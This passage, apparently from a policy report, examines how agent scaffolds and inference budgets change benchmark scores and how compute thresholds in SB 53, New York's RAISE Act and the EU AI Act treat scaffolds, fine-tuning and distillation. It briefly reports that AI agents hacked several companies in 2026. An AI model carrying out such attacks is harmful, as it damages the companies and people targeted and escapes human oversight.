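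The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models in standard scaffolds, published a score of 42% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that about a week later, a researcher named Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the same model did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed a score of 78%. Correcting grading errors then raised the score to 95%, an increase unrelated to the scaffold.

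Switching from HAL's scaffold to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered the older Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. The HAL team suspects that either Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code or the detailed instructions in HAL's scaffold had begun to hold stronger models back.

### When an elaborate scaffold added little

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, normally uses two fairly simple scaffolds. Readers had asked whether it was underestimating models by not using the companies' own products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those products with METR's scaffolds by the length of task a model can complete. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would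 produce. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down successor to SWE-agent with a command line as its only tool. In a typical comparison on 45 hard software tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average across four models, although Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's take up 800.

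*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports similar results for three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds, on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The three models were evidently close in strength, since the choice among them mattered so little.

Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did at a given price. But most of their comparisons start from HAL's general-purpose scaffold, in which a model takes every action by writing a Python program. This scaffold is a weak baseline for some tasks. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with it and 68% with SWE-agent, while GPT-5 scored 12% with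 it and 46% with SWE-agent.

The two sets of results are compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing an unsuitable scaffold with an adequate one. METR, Liu and Han mostly compared scaffolds that were already adequate, so further engineering could add less.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Developers now train models to use tools and correct their own mistakes, so scaffolds might add less than they used to. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The range narrows partly because of the benchmark itself, though. Brand and Denain estimate that 5 to 10% of its tasks are faulty, so scores in the high seventies have limited room to rise.

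*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the idea more directly by running five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks. Starace had registered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support it. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, had a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of 6. The 28-point gap falls to 14 when attempts affected by a software fault are included. The baseline scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which weakens the evidence, as does the fact that Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

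More recent models show the same uneven pattern. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four scaffolds that accept any model. These are the scores on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
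| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Li and colleagues scored one run per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Opus 5's gap of 27 points, or 17 tasks, is much less likely to be noise.

The records of these runs suggest why a scaffold suits one model and not another. PI puts no default time limit on commands, and 34 PI runs stalled on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, so it could do well without a default. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats a failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly left out a required part of an editing command. Kimi got its best result on all three of the study's benchmarks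 with openJiuwen.

Training a model to act as an agent may therefore make it more sensitive to its scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that companies gain an advantage by developing a model and a scaffold together. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, Claude Code was Opus 5's best scaffold on only two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

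Elaborate instructions and special tools seem to matter less than they did for GPT-4 Turbo. A poor match between model and scaffold can still substantially reduce performance, even for strong models. At least a simple scaffold is still essential, because a model that cannot run commands cannot attack a network.

### Separating the scaffold from the inference it uses

A scaffold can raise a score by giving the model better tools and feedback, or by running it for longer. Researchers can separate these effects cleanly by comparing two scaffolds with the same model, tasks and token budget, but few experiments do this. In most, each scaffold's design determines how many tokens it uses, and researchers compare the costs afterwards.

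Those costs show that more inference often doesn't improve results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. Liu and Han found that Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3-Flash, spent about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode did with the same model. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

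Much of the extra spending is on text the model reads. Claude Code sends its long instructions with every call and keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history. Short instructions don't guarantee a low bill, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with each step.

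Scaffolds add capability partly by making extra inference usable. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, so a long run can exceed what the model can read at once. Exceeding that limit ended 11 of 45 attempts with one small Qwen model, while the scaffolds that shorten the history lost at most one attempt this way. The other scaffolds also failed most of those 11 tasks, so the effect on the score was small, though it could be larger on longer tasks. AISI's tests with 50 million tokens also relied on a scaffold that shortened the history. The gains from scaffolding and inference therefore don't simply add up, because a larger inference budget helps more in a scaffold that can use it.

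### Who added the capability

In 2023 researchers connected several copies of GPT-4 to a web search, technical manuals and a laboratory robot that handles liquids. According to Davidson and colleagues, the system could plan a chemical synthesis from a single instruction, write the code for the robot and correct some of its own errors. It synthesised several substances. The researchers had not trained GPT-4, which could not have done any laboratory work without their equipment and software.

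A scaffold's effect on a score depends on the model inside it. On Terminal-Bench 4, switching from OpenHands to PI lowered Opus 5's score by 27 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 11. A regulator therefore can't divide a score into fixed shares for the model and the scaffold, or add a set number of points for PI to a model's score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) accordingly recommends testing a model in several scaffolds to judge the model, and testing the whole system to judge a product.

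Responsibility, like credit, is hard to divide when a model is used with a scaffold. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that one company may train a model, another may run it, and different people may use it and build a scaffold for it. Building a scaffold involves no training, so a training-compute trigger doesn't count it. Heim and Koessler had already noted that outside developers make many of the improvements to finished models, and considered it impractical to remeasure a model's compute after each one.

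The developer may also have had no chance to test the combination. OpenAI could not have tried GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent before releasing the model, because SWE-agent did not exist yet. The problem has since become harder to manage, as popular scaffolds now get more than two new versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. Even an existing scaffold is easy to overlook. HAL's team specialises in testing agents, yet it published a score for Opus 4.5 that was barely half what the model could achieve in a widely used product.

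METR's results are more reassuring, because if a simple loop brings out most of what a model can do, a developer can learn a lot by testing the model with one before release. Such testing works best for tasks such as programming, where the tools are standard. A developer is much less likely to anticipate a scaffold built around unusual equipment, like the chemistry robot, or around private data.

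How much a scaffold helps V4-Pro, the model that comes closest to a legal threshold, depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that V4-Pro scored 63% in its best scaffold on a benchmark of general command-line work, above the 58 to 59% that Opus 5 scored in its two worst, but Opus 5 was ahead whenever the two used the same scaffold. On the harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, V4-Pro scored no higher than 10% in any scaffold, while Opus 5 never fell below 30%. Results from four scaffolds don't establish the highest score V4-Pro could reach, but so far a better scaffold has not made up for its weakness on the hardest tasks.

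Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers test with the best scaffolds available, treat the results as a lower bound, and apply safeguards before a model reaches a worrying level of ability. The size of this safety margin is a guess, because nobody knows how much future scaffolds will add. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that developers watch how customers use a model and cut off dangerous uses. This is possible for a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, but not for DeepSeek's V4-Pro once someone has downloaded the weights and built a scaffold on their own machines.

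## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It mostly requires AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The amount of compute a developer used in training determines whether it has to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes much lighter duties.

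### The definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains four definitions, each of which builds on the one before:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model that learned from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably not qualify, however much compute its training took.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because whole-number arithmetic counts too, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to it.
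- A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers:

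| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
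| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using frontier models internally | No | Yes |

These duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. If OpenAI trained a small model with 10^25 operations and sold it with a large reasoning budget, SB 53 would not require a risk assessment of that model. The state encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

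CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, cites Epoch AI's estimate that only three models had passed the threshold by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number may be higher, since developers often don't disclose their training compute. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

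### Which operations count

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". This is broader than the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have trained a frontier model, although neither stage passes the threshold by itself.

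Inference at deployment doesn't count toward the threshold, because the threshold applies to the compute with which a model "was trained". Scaffolds don't count either. Even if a scaffold were treated as a material modification, writing the software would add almost nothing to a total of 10^26 operations.

SB 53 is less clear about how to count inference used for training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at each task are part of training, so the natural reading of the law includes them. But a developer may also run a model to write training data before the training run begins. The European Commission's guidelines generally count this compute, whereas SB 53 has no rule about it. A model near the threshold could qualify only if this compute is counted.

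Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", raises a similar problem. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that a developer could train a large teacher and release a student with similar abilities but far less training compute. Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer under the law, but it could release the student, the model customers would use, without a transparency report.

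### Four companies under the law

The definitions give clear answers for three of these four hypothetical companies:

| Company | Operations in training | Is it a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that trains a very large general-purpose model | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A laboratory that trains a smaller model and sells very long reasoning | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model | 2 × 10^26 by the original developer, 10^24 by the company | Disputed |
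| A company that only builds a scaffold | None | No |

The laboratory with the very large model becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the training run, because it intends to pass the threshold. If it earns less than $500 million a year, it has only the basic duties.

The law does not cover the laboratory that sells long reasoning, however long its model runs. If the model uses about 10^11 operations per token, as V4-Pro does, inference will have used 10^26 operations once customers have processed a quadrillion tokens, but this will not make the laboratory a frontier developer. It would become one only if it used more than 7 × 10^25 further operations to train the model.

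In principle, a laboratory just below the threshold has a reason to improve its product with longer reasoning instead of more training. The incentive is probably weak, because the duties are light and the maximum civil penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of a training run near the threshold.

The scaffold company is also outside the law because it did not train anything, even if its software gives the model new tools and runs a hundred attempts in parallel. If it uses a frontier model, that model's developer still has duties, but nobody does if it uses V4-Pro, because DeepSeek's training compute was well below the California threshold.

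### Whether a fine-tuner inherits the original compute

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download, for their own products. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether such a company must add the original developer's compute to its own. In the table's example, the company used only 10^24 operations for fine-tuning, but the finished model took just over 2 × 10^26 in total to train.

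Curl writes that the statute "seems to say yes", because it counts compute across all stages of training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. The count includes the original training run and changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and this wording does not require the same company to have done both.

But the cumulative count is part of the definition of a frontier model, and the duties fall on frontier developers. To be a frontier developer, a company must have trained, or started to train, such a model, and the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" on it must pass the threshold. The fine-tuning company has trained a frontier model, at least in part, but has itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

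This narrower reading seems to fit the text better. If training a frontier model were enough to make a company a frontier developer, the words about the compute that "the person" used would be redundant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final vote, also describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary compute.

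According to the copy of the vetoed SB 1047 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*), a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning passed a separate compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such rule. This omission is only weak evidence for the narrower reading, because legislators may have meant to leave fine-tuners out or may have thought that the cumulative count already included them.

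Each reading has awkward results. Under the cumulative reading, a company could become subject to the law by doing minor work on someone else's model. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this had happened, and regulators would have the same difficulty, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute.

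Under the narrower reading, according to Curl, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes legal software, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer abilities near the frontier with little oversight. A model could even count as a frontier model when no company counts as its frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model would pass the threshold, although neither company used that much compute itself.

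Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. This would include Google and exclude Airbnb, but officials would have to decide what "substantial" means.

For now, the dispute matters only for open-weight models trained with close to 10^26 operations or more. To make V4-Pro a frontier model, a company fine-tuning it would need to add roughly 9 × 10^25 operations, about nine times what DeepSeek used for pretraining, but the dispute will matter more as open-weight models grow. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, still listed which companies the law should cover among California's main design choices.

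### What covered developers must assess

A law can cover developers without regard to scaffolds or inference and still require them to consider both when they assess risk. SB 53 imposes that requirement only indirectly.

A large frontier developer must publish a plan describing how it decides whether a frontier model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The plan must also cover safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The list of duties does not mention tools, scaffolds or inference budgets. The Assembly Committee notes that the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

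The definition of catastrophic risk is a stronger reason to test models with scaffolds. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk can come from deploying the model, which includes making it available to others for "combination with other software". The definition excludes harm from such a combination only if the model did not materially contribute to it.

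The incidents in the definition include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model can do this only if software runs its commands, so a developer that tested a model only as a chatbot would have trouble showing that it had assessed this risk.

The case for testing with a large inference budget is weaker, because it depends mainly on the word "foreseeable". A developer that sells runs of 50 million tokens can hardly call their use unforeseeable, but it could more plausibly call a budget that nobody yet offers unforeseeable. AISI's tests showed that the best models can complete much longer hacking tasks with a larger budget. But SB 53 doesn't specify a testing budget, so tests with a small one might satisfy it.

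A developer's own promises can require more than the statute does. Large frontier developers must follow their published plans and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. California's attorney general can enforce a company's promise to test its models in strong scaffolds at a stated token budget, but has much less to enforce if the plan is vaguer.

SB 53 also gives developers some discretion over how to treat improvements after release. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers must explain in their general plans how they decide what qualifies. A company that raised its model's reasoning limit tenfold without changing the weights could argue that it had not modified the model. If an outside company released a much better scaffold, the model's developer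 would not have to publish a new report, because it would not have modified the model. A large developer would still have to review its general plan at least once a year, but the statute does not require it to repeat the model's tests.

These duties are therefore useful mainly for models already above the threshold. They could push OpenAI to test its largest models with good scaffolds, but they don't require anyone to test V4-Pro.

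### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

Other legislators have mostly copied California's definitions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in 2025, used a different test. The state amended the act in March 2026, before it took effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new definition of a frontier model as nearly identical to California's.

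| Law | Status | Training compute | Separate rule for derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Replaced in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Distilled models costing at least $5 million in compute |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | None |
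| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Same as California | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft in the US House of Representatives | Same as California | None |

None of these definitions counts inference at deployment or anything a scaffold adds. New York's original rule on distillation came closest to going beyond a model's own training compute. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the rule could have covered models trained with less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold.

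CSIS suggests that New York's legislators dropped the rule because it named a single technique and would have missed other ways of making small models powerful. The criticism is reasonable, but the amended law doesn't cover those other techniques either. Removing the $100 million minimum, by contrast, widened the law to include developers that pass 10^26 operations for less than that amount.

New York's text also explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cooley points out that later training could push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not. Because New York borrowed California's wording, the same dispute about companies that fine-tune someone else's model will probably arise there.

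Illinois differs more in the duties it imposes than in its definition. CSIS reports that SB 315 requires outside evaluations, which California and New York leave optional. An independent evaluator might use a better scaffold or a larger token budget than the developer would, but the requirement doesn't apply to developers below 10^26 operations.

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The same week, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main state laws into federal law and then override the states. If Congress did this with California's definition, the states could lose the ability to try a different trigger.

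Legislators have other options, as a Michigan bill, HB 4668, shows. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous year. This could reach cheaper models from well-funded companies. But it would still not cover a company that builds scaffolding and trains no models, because the test is based on development spending.

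### The annual review of the definitions

California's legislators expected SB 53's definitions to become outdated. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They also required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

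Under the final text, the department can recommend changes but only the legislature can make them, although Curl writes that the department "can update this definition". An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power, which the Assembly Committee lists among several changes made to address opposition to the bill. Maldonado notes that the European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's compute threshold itself.

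The department may still propose something very different from a compute threshold. The Assembly Committee expected that its recommendations could include criteria based on what models can do. The California Department of Technology lists the considerations that the statute sets for the review. Three of them concern how well a definition would work in practice:

- **Early determination:** a company should, if possible, be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law will cover it.
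- **Simplicity:** it should be easy to determine whether a company or model qualifies.
- **Outside verifiability:** people other than the developer should be able to check the answer.

Training compute does well on the first two criteria, as Heim and Koessler argued. It does less well on verifiability by outsiders, who often have to guess at totals that companies keep secret. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models but leave these strengths and weaknesses mostly unchanged.

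A definition based on inference at deployment would have trouble with all three. Before release, a developer can set a maximum reasoning budget for its own service but cannot know how many attempts customers will make or what scaffolds they will build. If the weights are public, it may never find out. Outsiders could not easily check private use either.

A developer cannot run capability tests on a model that doesn't exist yet, and the choice of scaffold and token budget complicates them. But once a model is available, outsiders can test it, which may make its capabilities easier to verify than its training compute. The statute requires the department to take the criteria into account and to aim for early and simple answers "if possible", so a definition that did badly on one criterion would still be allowed.

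The department must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and the public comments it accepted until the end of May 2026. If Congress adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The Great American AI Act could therefore entrench the 10^26 threshold in California even if it did not override state law.

The department does not appear to have published its first review yet. In August 2026, the State of California's official register entry for the review, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report.

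A separate review has moved faster. In September 2026, after AI agents hacked several companies, Newsom ordered another state agency to study stronger safety laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls for the study to cover independent checks, a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and a broader definition of reportable incidents. It does not call for a new definition of a frontier model.

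Newsom announced the agency's recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement does not include a new compute threshold, but it calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the legislature took that phrase literally, the laboratory selling long reasoning and the company building a scaffold would both have duties, however much training compute they used.

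## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Unlike SB 53, which uses training compute to define a frontier model, the EU AI Act uses it as evidence of a model's ability. The Act's strictest duties apply to models as capable as the most advanced ones, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be that capable. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply these duties to models below the threshold.

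### A test of capability

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can form part of many different products. The European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. A model trained with less compute might still qualify if it has broad abilities, but one trained with 10^24 operations only to play chess would not.

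Some general-purpose models also have "systemic risk". Article 3 ties this to "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51, the EU AI Act's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, provides two routes into the category:

- **High-impact capabilities:** the model has them according to suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
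- **Designation:** the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

The standard for "high-impact capabilities" is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects it to rise as those models improve. If longer reasoning and better scaffolds strengthen every model, one that trails the leaders could become dangerous without meeting the standard. The Act's presumption would still cover that model if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Otherwise, the Commission would have to argue that the model's capabilities or impact equalled those of the leaders.

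The Act's literal wording already covers a model below the threshold that matches the leading models, even without a decision by the Commission. But its developer would probably not have to report it. According to the guidelines, until the Commission adds other benchmarks or indicators, a developer must notify it only if a model passes 10^25 operations or if the developer heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer whose model matched the leading ones from below the threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 reportedly did, could therefore wait for the Commission to notice.

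### Contesting the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations or after it learns that the model will. Developers allocate chips to large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. They report the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total for as long as it works on the model.

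The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also advises the developer to describe the model's expected tool use and context length (the amount of text it can handle at once). Tools and long runs don't add to the compute total, but they can affect whether the developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 should have an easier case than one at 10^26.

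A developer cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that its developer must manage. The developer's duties continue while it contests the presumption, and end only when the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the arguments. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If a developer persuaded the Commission that its model was weak at long tasks and then released a scaffold that enabled the model to complete them, it would arguably have to notify the Commission again, even though it had done no more training.

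### Designation and Annex XIII

For a model below the threshold, the burden of proof is reversed. The Commission has to justify a designation, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act:

| Point | Criterion | Could it reflect scaffolds or inference at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | No |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | No |
| (c) | Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | No |
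| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | No |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and tools | Yes |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through the model's reach | Only indirectly |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Only indirectly |

Point (e) tells the Commission to consider the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Weights have access to tools only when someone puts them in a scaffold, so the Commission has to look at how the model works in use. The wording does not specify whose scaffold matters. Anthropic supplies Claude Code for its own models, but customers can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro in scaffolds that DeepSeek has never seen.

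The annex does not mention inference compute. It also does not define "scalability", which might refer to how much a model improves with a larger inference budget or to how easily someone can run many copies. The reference to evaluations is more useful, because every evaluation needs a token budget and nothing in the annex stops the Commission from choosing a large one.

A designation based on reach could be easier to support than one based on ability. The Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. This test works well for a company that sells access through accounts, but people who download open weights and run them on their own machines may never register with anyone.

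A designated developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, giving new reasons why the model no longer poses systemic risk. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

### What enters the count

Under the Act, cumulative training compute covers work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This wording excludes inference for customers.

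Suppose a developer trains a new model partly on text written by an older, larger one. The older model has 50 billion active parameters and writes 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 50 billion × 20 trillion, or 2 × 10^24, operations. The developer keeps the best quarter of the text and doesn't publish it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the count would be:

| Work | Operations | Counted |
|---|---|---|
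| Pretraining the new model | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic text, including the discarded part | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Originally training the older model | 5 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^23 | 0 |
| Safety tests | 10^23 | 0 |
| Answering customers' questions in the first year | 4 × 10^25 | 0 |
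| **Total** | | **1.05 × 10^25** |

The new model passes the threshold only because the compute used to generate the discarded text counts. Without it, the total would be 9 × 10^24. The developer's inference for customers uses twenty times as much compute as generating the text did, but none of it counts toward the total.

Under the guidelines, a developer that merges several models or starts from existing weights must include the compute that produced those weights. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Failed experiments don't count if they contributed only knowledge for the researchers. The guidelines don't specifically address a developer that uses a model to answer customers' questions and later trains on the answers. If the answers count as private synthetic data, some of the compute used to generate them could be added to the training total retrospectively.

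### The one-third rule

The Act calls a company a model's "provider" if it develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

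V4-Pro's pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is about 3.2 × 10^24. If that estimate represents the model's full training compute, the rule gives these results for four hypothetical companies:

| Work on V4-Pro | Training operations added | Share of the original | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on legal documents | 10^23 | 1% | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 10^24 | 10% | No |
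| Much more reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^24 | 41% | Yes |
| Building a scaffold and running it on 20,000 jobs | 0 | 0% | No |

The scaffold company's training compute stays at zero however much inference it uses. Suppose its software makes 100 attempts at each job, with 50 million tokens per attempt. At 10^11 operations per token, each job uses 5 × 10^20 operations, and 20,000 jobs use 10^25, which equals the EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk.

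The company that adds 4 × 10^24 operations has the clearest new duties. It becomes the provider of a model built on existing weights, so it would apparently have to count DeepSeek's compute as well as its own. The total is 1.37 × 10^25 operations, which creates the presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines thus offer an answer on whether a fine-tuner must count the original developer's compute, which SB 53 leaves open.

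The company that adds 10^24 operations ends up with a model that took 1.07 × 10^25 operations in total, which exceeds the threshold. But the company falls well short of the one-third test, and DeepSeek did not carry out the extra training, so it seems that nobody would have to notify the Commission about the model.

A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. If V4-Pro's compute were unknown and its developer had not classified it as a systemic-risk model, a fine-tuner would become a provider after using about a hundredth of the compute that the normal test requires.

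The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that it expects a modification this large to change a model significantly. But smaller modifications may also do so. Toolformer, for example, improved greatly on some tasks after fine-tuning that used hundreds of times less compute than the one-third threshold. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that makes such a change as a provider. It would find this harder if the company had only built a scaffold, which can raise performance just as much but doesn't modify the model.

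Few companies are likely to meet the test soon, and the Commission calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". When the guidelines were in draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission's AI Office, which implements these rules, knew of no modification large enough to bring a company into the systemic-risk category.

### Where a third party's agent falls

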